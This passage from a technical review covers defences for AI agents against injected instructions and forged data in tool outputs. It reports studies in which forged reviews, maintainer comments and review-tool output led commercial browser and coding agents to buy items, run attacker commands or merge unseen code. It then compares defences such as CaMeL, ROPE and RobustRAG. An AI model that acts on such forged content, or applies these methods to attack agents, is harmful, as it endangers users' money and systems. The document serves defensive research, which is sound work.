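The plan still prevents some of the worst outcomes, because the attacker can cause only the harm that the planned tools allow. This helps a lot against an attacker who wants a copy of the inbox, but not against the dishonest buyer in the marketplace example, who needs only the refund tool that the task already uses.

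Conditional steps weaken even the guarantee about tool calls. If the agent creates a calendar event only when the quarantined model answers "yes", an attacker who controls that answer also controls whether the agent calls the tool.

δ is 0 for complete calls only if every argument and every condition comes from data the attacker can't write. The agent then can't act on untrusted data, even when that data is true.

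### When data imitates metadata

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues tested these defences against agent data injection, an attack in which a model mistakes untrusted content for trusted metadata, such as the sender of an email. In the email task, the body of one message could imitate a separate message from the user's manager announcing the new deadline.

An ordinary program would not make this mistake, because it reads structured data with a parser, which follows an exact grammar to decide where each field begins and ends. The parser treats text inside the body of an email as part of the body, whatever it looks like. A language model instead infers the structure from patterns in the text, so a passage that resembles the start of a new record can have much the same effect as a real one.

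Forged data can fool a model without accurately imitating the real format. Choi and colleagues gave six models structured data containing forged entries and asked simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. On records in JSON, a common format for structured text, the models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases. GPT-5.2 was fooled about as often when the forgery used the wrong punctuation, which a parser would have rejected. Completeness mattered more, and incomplete forged records succeeded only 11.8% to 20.0% of the time.

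They also made the attack work on commercial products:

- On a shopping page, a product review imitated a button for reading more reviews but carried the reference number of the "Buy Now" button. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser were all vulnerable.
- A comment on a software project imitated a reply from one of its maintainers. When the user asked for the maintainer's fix, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could be led to run the attacker's command.
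- The description of a proposed code change imitated the output of a review tool showing harmless code. The same three coding agents could be led to merge the change without looking at the real code.

The coding agents asked the user for permission before running a command or merging a change. This gave little protection because their explanations repeated the error. For example, Claude Code described the attacker's software package as the maintainer's suggestion.

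Choi and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to the developers before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. The paper doesn't mention any fixes.

### How the defences performed

For the main comparison, Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on a modified version of AgentDojo. They used 96 of its user tasks, changed the tool outputs to JSON and added 108 data injection attacks. They also ran the benchmark's 935 existing instruction attacks.

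With no added defence, the instruction attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and the data attacks 49.1%. GPT-5.2's training had already made it resistant to these commands, so the defences had little left to do against them. No defence let more than 0.7% of the instruction attacks through. The results for the data attacks were very different:

| Added defence | Data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
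|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Input classifier | 50.0% | – |
| Action checker | 45.4% | – |
| IsolateGPT (plan-then-execute) | 40.7% | – |
| Randomised field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL, two models without policies | 25.0% | – |
| CaMeL Normal | 23.1% | – |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL Strict | 0% | 36.5% |

The paper's text gives the share of completed tasks for only four of the nine settings. One percentage point is about one attack, so Progent and the two weaker versions of CaMeL performed about equally well.

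The classifier and the action checker failed because they look for signs that a data attack doesn't have. The classifier flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 data attacks. The action checker allowed 94 of the data attacks, because a misled agent is still trying to do what the user asked. It referred the other 14 to a human reviewer and gave the right reason for only one.

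IsolateGPT kept the agent to its plan, but the forged data could still supply the arguments. Choi and colleagues suspect IsolateGPT did slightly better than no defence because the part of the agent that carries out the plan attends more closely to the expected format. Progent stopped an attack when one of its rules happened to restrict the forged argument. Choi and colleagues seem to have used an earlier version of Progent than the one described above, so the current version may perform differently.

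CaMeL without policies tests the dual-LLM pattern by itself. Forged records misled the quarantined model into returning false values, which the planning model then used in later calls.

CaMeL Normal should have caught many of these values by their labels, but it did little better because of a bug. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool output, the software didn't copy the "untrusted" label to the new variable, so the value passed the policy checks. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1% therefore measures one implementation, in which a small programming error undid a formal guarantee, and a corrected version might do much better.

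Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer to the user as well as the tool calls. With these policies, CaMeL Strict, which also tracks implicit flows, stopped all 108 attacks. But the agent completed only 35 of the 96 ordinary tasks, compared with 83 without a defence. The bound suggests this trade-off between security and usefulness.

Some of the lost tasks may have failed for reasons unrelated to security. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL's runs with another model, MiniMax-M2.7. In 5,581 attacked runs, both the attack and the user's task failed, and 4,706 of these runs contained at most two tool calls. The planning model has to write one correct program in advance, and the run can end early if the program has an error or a value lacks the labels it needs. An agent that stops early is also hard to attack, so part of CaMeL's apparent security may come from these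 short runs. A model that writes better programs could recover some of the lost tasks.

#### Randomised identifiers

The defence with the least overhead in the table adds a random string to each field name. An attacker who writes an email in advance can't know the string, so a forged "sender" field won't match the real ones. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, already gives the elements of a web page random reference numbers, and the shopping attack failed against it for this reason.

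When Choi and colleagues tested the models by themselves, random names reduced the attack's success rate on JSON records from 31.3–43.3% to at most 3.0%. On web pages, the rate fell to zero unless the attacker guessed the right number, in which case it was 60–100%.

Random names protected complete agents less, and 28.7% of attacks on them still succeeded. Most of the successful attacks added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, an agent adding up a month's transactions included a fake one even though its field names were wrong. Software could easily reject such an item, but here the model had to detect it.

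Deleting punctuation from untrusted text also worked on JSON records, but it damaged web addresses and file paths that the models needed. The models' accuracy on unattacked records fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

Neither method would stop the original email about the deadline, which doesn't need to imitate anything.

### False claims in plain sight

Zhang and colleagues studied this simpler kind of attack in November 2026, using 90 cases built like the marketplace refund. They tested seven defences with five models, the newest of which were Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.

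Three of the defences, including DRIFT and ARGUS, combine ideas from this section with filtering. DRIFT removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs, and its full version also checks each call against a plan and a list of expected arguments. ARGUS allows a call that changes something only if it finds support for the call in the user's request or in content it doesn't consider suspicious.

| Defence | Commands that succeeded | False claims about the facts that succeeded | All attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
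|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 18.6% | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| DRIFT, removal only | 2.4% | 12.1% | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | 2.5% | 11.4% | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| ARGUS | 8.1% | 12.3% | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Progent | 12.4% | 18.1% | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Adding a plan to DRIFT gave no extra protection overall and reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Progent barely reduced the attacks, because a fraudulent refund uses the same tool as a legitimate one. Zhang and colleagues examined the harmful calls that two of the models tried to make and found that Progent blocked 8 of 116, while the full version of DRIFT blocked 3 of 57. All 11 blocks came from checks on the call's arguments rather than on which tool the agent was using.

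CaMeL stopped false claims as effectively as it stopped commands. Zhang and colleagues had written its policies for this benchmark to require that values such as amounts and recipients come from trusted fields. In the refund case, the buyer's figure of $1,074.99 comes from an untrusted field, so it can't be used as the refund amount, however convincing the explanation is.

Isolation can stop false data when a policy controls the argument that matters and a trusted source supplies the right value. But this version of CaMeL completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, which makes it impractical. Like CaMeL Strict, it also had fewer opportunities to do harm because it finished so few tasks.

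### Cheaper designs

*AgentSys*, by Wen and colleagues, isolates untrusted text by having a main agent start a separate worker agent for each tool call. The worker reads the raw output and returns only the fields that the main agent asked for, in a fixed format that ordinary software checks. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate to 0.78%, and the agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% without the defence.

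Unlike CaMeL, *AgentSys* doesn't require a complete plan in advance, which probably explains much of the difference in cost. But its format check doesn't test whether a value is true. If the main agent requests a deadline as a date, the check accepts either Friday or next Wednesday, whichever is correct. AgentDojo's standard attacks are commands, so the 0.78% result doesn't show how well *AgentSys* would resist false data.

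*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its own sequence of tool calls but restricts where sensitive arguments can come from. Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and other trusted information, then sets a rule for the source of each sensitive argument. For example, an amount of money might have to come from the request itself, a sender the user named, or the user's own protected records.

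Separate software records the origin of everything the agent reads, using information an outsider can't forge, such as a verified sender address. Before a tool call that changes something, *ROPE* checks that each restricted value appears in full in an accepted source. The check doesn't use a language model, so rewording the attack doesn't help.

Unlike a policy that excludes all outside data, *ROPE* allows some of it. If the user asks the agent to pay the amount in Alice's email, *ROPE* can accept a figure from Alice's verified message and reject one from a message that merely claims to be hers. Its design should also stop the forged emails in Choi and colleagues' attack, because *ROPE* takes the sender from the mail system, not from the model's reading of the text.

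Ma and colleagues tested *ROPE* on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. Without a defence, an agent using GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, completed 46.7% of ordinary tasks, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. With *ROPE*, it completed 36.7% of the tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. It completed only 18.3% of the tasks with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. Across four models, between 0.2% and 0.3% of attacks succeeded against *ROPE*, and the best-performing model retained 84% of its usual task completion.

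The guarantee is that no value found only in text an attacker can write will reach a restricted argument. Ma and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead the user through the agent's reply. *ROPE* would also probably leave the text of the message to Bob unrestricted, since the user asked for a summary of whatever the emails contain. An attacker might still persuade the agent to choose the wrong value from an accepted source, such as last month's amount from an email that lists several amounts.

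### What a label leaves out

A label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. Suppose the agent takes the project deadline from a company calendar that only managers can edit. The software correctly labels the calendar as trusted. If a manager has typed the wrong date, or an attacker has stolen a manager's password, Bob still gets the wrong deadline, even though the plan, the permissions and the label checks all worked as intended. Zhang and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES also enforce rules about sources but don't establish that an approved source is right.

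In the theory's terms, labelling a field as trusted means assuming that the adversary can't alter it. The guarantee holds only if this assumption is true, and belief tracking had the same weakness.

Labelling is harder in practice than in the experiments. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so their labels were guaranteed to match what the attacker could do. A company that deploys an agent has no list of the fields attackers will use, and has to work out for itself who can write to each field of each tool.

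Many tasks have no trusted field to use instead. If the user asks for a hotel's room price, the agent may have only the hotel's page and a few booking sites, all of which outsiders control. A strict policy prevents the agent from using any of these prices to make a booking. A looser policy lets the agent use them with the label still attached, but the prices may be wrong.

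## Can independent sources or authenticated data give a guarantee?

An agent looking up a hotel's room price may not be able to trust any single page, but an attacker who can alter two of ten booking sites can't necessarily alter the other eight. By comparing all ten, the agent may find the right price without knowing which pages are false.

This kind of guarantee limits how many observations the attacker controls, but not what the attacker writes in them. In the theory's terms, the perturbation set B(s) contains every list of ten reports that differs from the true list in at most k′ places. A changed digit and a completely forged page each count as one false report.

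### Counting votes

Suppose eight of ten sources support answer A, two support B, and the agent goes with the majority. If an attacker replaces two of A's sources with false ones that support B, A still wins 6 to 4. Replacing three gives a 5–5 tie, so the answer is certified against any two corrupted sources but not against three.

Each replacement takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so A's lead shrinks by two. An answer that leads by m votes is safe against k′ replacements whenever

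m > 2k′

The agent can also apply this rule to a vote that someone may already have tampered with. If it sees 8 to 2 for A and at most two of the reports are false, the true vote was at worst 6 to 4, so A would have won without the attack. A could still be wrong, because honest sources can be mistaken.

Two false reports can reverse a 6–4 vote, so δ is 1 and the earlier bound on damage, α·δ, gives no useful guarantee here. A certificate for a single question depends only on the votes for that question.

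### From votes to written answers

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence based on this idea, called RobustRAG. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software retrieves documents and a language model answers from them. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so one corrupted passage can change only one of the answers being combined. An ordinary system puts all the passages in one prompt, where a single false passage can affect how the model uses the others.

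For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. The attacker in the main experiments adds passages, and each addition pushes the lowest-ranked passage out of the top ten. This can be a weaker attack than replacing passages of the attacker's choice. If the two sources for B rank last in the example above, adding four passages for B pushes out those two and two of A's, and A still wins 6 to 4.

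A simple vote doesn't work for written answers, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts the keywords in the separate answers, at most once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from only the frequent ones. An attack can change whether a keyword is included only if its count is neither too high nor too low. To certify an answer, a program tries every combination of these keywords and records the worst result. If there are too many combinations to try, it counts the question as uncertified.

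Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, on questions about the news. With no attack, it answered 81% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Its certified accuracy was 71%, meaning that for 71% of the questions, no attacker controlling one added passage could make the answer wrong. For written answers, accuracy was 71% with no attack, and certified accuracy was 38%.

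The certificate covers planted commands as well as false facts, because it allows the attacker to write any text. In one test with a planted command, an ordinary system's accuracy fell to 5%, while RobustRAG scored 72%. RobustRAG's worst-case accuracy must lie between the 38% that the proof guarantees and the 72% measured in this test. Certified accuracy falls to zero when the attacker controls five of the ten passages.

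*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies a similar method to training data, which it divides into 500 parts. In the median test case, it certifies an agent's tool call against 249 poisoned training examples, just under half the number of parts. This protects against an attacker who corrupts the model's training, but not against false observations given to the agent while it is running.

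### Later defences for retrieval

RobustRAG loses a lot of information when it reduces documents to keywords. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead. Like RobustRAG, it first answers from each document separately, but a second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and gives that set to the language model.

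If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake, this procedure keeps exactly the honest documents whenever they are in the majority. Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for an imperfect checker. If attackers control at most a fifth of the documents, the probability that a false document gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

With eight honest documents, the weaker theorem holds only if the checker wrongly reports a contradiction between two of them less than about 6% of the time. The permitted rate falls as the number of documents rises. The proof also assumes that the checker's errors are independent, which seems doubtful when one attacker has written several documents to exploit the same weakness. In simulations with ten documents and an imperfect checker, the method withstood about three false ones.

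Shen and colleagues also compared the systems on news questions, using GPT-4o-mini and one document with a planted command among the ten:

| System | No attack | False document ranked first | False document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no accuracy when nobody attacks it. But its results under attack are for particular attacks, and Shen and colleagues don't report a certified accuracy that would show how much a better attack could achieve.

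Two defences from 2026 prove properties less directly related to whether an answer is correct. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far a few false passages can move the embedding that summarises the retrieved text. With 20% of the passages poisoned, the system was 71% accurate on one set of questions, and 1% of attacks succeeded. The proof doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a small movement in the embedding might still change a date.

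In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) filter documents by measuring how each one changes the internal state of a separate model. They prove that the filter removes every poisoned document if fewer than half are poisoned and the poisoned ones affect the model differently enough from the honest ones. The second condition is an assumption about the model that false documents might not always satisfy. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, the filter cut the attack success rate from 38% to 3%, but it also lowered accuracy without an attack from 78% to 71%.

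### When ten sources are fewer than ten

All these guarantees depend on the number of sources an attacker can corrupt, and copying can make that number much larger than it looks. Suppose five of the eight sources for A copied the same press release. An attacker who alters the release before those sources copy it changes five votes, and B wins 7 to 3. If the agent counts the five copies as one source, A leads 4 to 2. Replacing one of A's sources then gives a tie, so the answer isn't certified against even one corrupted origin.

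To count this way, the agent has to know which sources copied which. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a test in which a language model traces each cited source to the origin of its evidence, and sources that only paraphrase one another count as one. Tracing is likely to be difficult in practice. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that generative AI makes it easy to retell a claim in new words, which hides the common origin. All the fake praise for the Apollo-9 fitness tracker, for example, came from one television investigation.

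Attackers can also coordinate better than honest sources do. If seven honest sites list seven slightly different prices for a room and three forged ones all list 80 dollars, the forged price gets the most votes.

A guarantee can also depend on search ranking. Xiang and colleagues let the attacker place false passages at any rank but assume that the search engine returns few of them. Shen and colleagues rely more on ranking. For larger collections, their system repeatedly samples two documents from the top 50, favoring higher-ranked ones. The guarantee requires each sample to have a better than 50% chance of containing no false documents. With the weights from their experiments, about 87% of samples are clean when the attacker controls the bottom 25 documents. The guarantee no longer applies when the attacker controls the top four, because only 43% of samples are then clean.

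None of these guarantees holds against an attacker who runs the search tool. Ten pages fetched through one tool are a single source if the attacker can rewrite everything the tool returns, though they may be ten independent sources if the attacker can only edit pages. The guarantees therefore don't cover the experiments in which a proxy altered every relevant search result.

### One answer or many actions

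Reinforcement learning researchers have certified whole sequences of actions, but only against small changes to the agent's observations. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) adds random noise to each observation, as in the certificate described earlier, so that a small change can have only a limited effect on the probability of any outcome.

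For noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the usual smoothing formula gives the size of this effect. Suppose the noisy agent succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks it, and the changes over the whole episode have a combined size of at most ε. Its chance of success under attack is then at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. An agent that normally succeeds 90% of the time still succeeds at least 78% of the time if ε is half of σ. The proof has to allow for an adversary who chooses each change after seeing what the agent has done so far, so Kumar and colleagues extended a standard result about distinguishing two distributions to cover this case.

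The same method gives a lower bound on average reward by estimating how often the total reward exceeds each of several thresholds and then allowing for the attack (*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) certify individual actions as well as the total reward over a limited number of steps. They tested their method on two Atari games, a driving simulation and CartPole.

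| Method | What it certifies | Changes it allows | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Quality of an answer | Any text in up to k′ documents | One answer |
| Policy smoothing | Total reward | Small numerical changes | A limited number of steps |
| CROP | Individual actions or total reward | Small numerical changes | One step, or a limited number |

Policy smoothing doesn't carry over easily to false tool outputs, because they needn't be close to the true ones. RobustRAG handles arbitrary text, but its guarantee covers only a single answer.

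Certifying every answer can sometimes protect a whole task, because the agent then gets the same first answer with or without the attack, asks the same second question, and so on. This works only if the agent's choices aren't random, the attacker stays within the limit at every step, and the attack doesn't change the world itself. The agent must also keep the separate documents out of its later prompts, or a false one that was outvoted earlier could still influence a later step.

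The main difficulty is that many answers aren't certified. If each answer has a 71% chance of being certified, independently of the others, then all five answers in a five-step task are certified only 18% of the time. If the answers aren't independent, there could be no task with all five certified, since the 29% of failures could fall on different tasks at each step. If an attack changes an uncertified answer, the agent may ask a different next question and retrieve documents that the original analysis didn't cover. RobustRAG's tests covered only questions that need a single search.

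Even within a single decision, guarantees against two separate errors may not protect against both together. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that approves transactions using a risk score. The policy accepts scores up to 0.60 from a credit check but only up to 0.52 from a sanctions screening. The agent receives a score of 0.46 labelled "credit check", and the score may be off by up to 0.10. If only the score is wrong, it is at most 0.56, which is within the credit check limit. If only the label is wrong, the score comes from a sanctions screening, and 0.46 is within that limit too. If both are wrong, the true score could be 0.56 against a limit of 0.52, so the agent should not approve the transaction.

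CAGE checks every permitted combination of errors and sends the decision to a person if any combination would make the action unsafe. When the policy is a set of explicit rules, the check takes less than a microsecond. In a test on real card transactions, CAGE cleared 57% of decisions automatically. But the method assumes recent data, and scores in that test drifted past the permitted error after about ten seconds. Delattre and colleagues exclude compromised tools and multi-step tasks from the guarantee.

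### What a signature shows

A digital signature lets a recipient check that the holder of a particular secret key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. If the shop's stock app signed its reports, a forger who intercepted one couldn't change the 2 to a 20 without the change being detectable. The forger could still resend a correctly signed report of 20 cartons from last week.

*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes a defense against this for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each message would carry the server's identity, the time, a random number that the server uses only once, and an authentication code. The agent's software would reject any message that was more than 30 seconds old or reused a number.

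Other systems keep records for later inspection. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) creates a signed receipt for each tool call, containing the tool's name, the arguments, the time and a digital fingerprint of the output. *ContextNest* (2026) records which documents an agent used, who wrote them and whether anyone has altered them since. If an agent pays a forged invoice, such records could help investigators trace the false information to its source.

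Like information-flow labels, these records don't show that the information is true. If someone breaks into the stock app, it will sign a false count. In the theory's terms, signatures can shrink B(s) by removing reports that were changed in transit, but B(s) still contains every report the signer might send. Signatures also don't make sources independent, because one person can hold ten keys.

It also matters which messages are signed. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of four large AI providers, Anthropic and Google, sign parts of their models' output. These signatures let each provider confirm that nobody has altered its model's reasoning or, in Google's case, its tool calls, but they don't authenticate what the tool sends back.

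### Checking through a second channel

An agent can check a result against another source, for example by looking at the bank's own records after a payment service reports success.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes such a check for accidental faults. A payment request may time out after the server has made the payment, and an agent that retries without checking pays twice. The software reads the server's records first and retries only if the action did not take effect. It also attaches an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request. In 300 simulated runs, half of them with the check, it significantly reduced duplicate actions and had little effect on the share of tasks completed.

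Reading the result back too soon can cause a new error, because some databases take time to show an update. The agent may see the old record and conclude that the payment failed. The software therefore waits before checking and can treat the result as unknown.

To protect against an attacker, a second channel has to be independent of the first. Suppose an attacker controls each of two channels 5% of the time. If the channels are independent, the attacker controls both only 0.25% of the time. If the same company runs both, an attacker inside that company may control both, and the figure could stay at 5%. In Tao and Yin's experiment, agents never recovered when the same proxy had altered every relevant entry, however carefully they checked.

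An agent also has to use the check. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two models 31 mathematics problems and altered at most one tool result per attempt. Without an extra check, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 72.4% of the problems in which it received a false result, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 81.5%. When the software required the models to reconsider before submitting a final answer, both solved all of these problems.

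Making the check optional helped much less, with scores between 79% and 85%. The agents consulted an independent reviewer in only 7 of 54 attempts, although all seven answers were correct. The required check made each model wrongly distrust a correct result in one of 31 problems, but this didn't lower its accuracy.

These results are much better than those from telling agents to verify conflicting results, probably because the task was easier. The models could do most of the arithmetic without a tool, and a repeated tool call returned the true result. In 11 of the 55 attempts with a required check, the agent repeated the call. The experiment is good evidence for requiring a check instead of leaving it to the model, but it doesn't show how well the check would work against an attacker who alters every call.

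Checks can be slow and expensive. RobustRAG takes 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. According to *Sherlock* (2025), adding one verifier to a language model's output can increase the delay by up to 28.9 times and the cost by up to 53.2 times, and checking every step of a long task multiplies the expense. *HALLMARK* (2026) found that citation checkers able to search for information made 2.0 to 2.9 model calls per reference instead of one, and cost two to five times as much, without a proportional improvement.

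Independent checks are therefore best saved for actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. In the invoice example, a reliable phone call was almost as useful as an accurate record. The same call would be wasted on a search result that the agent only uses to decide which page to open next.
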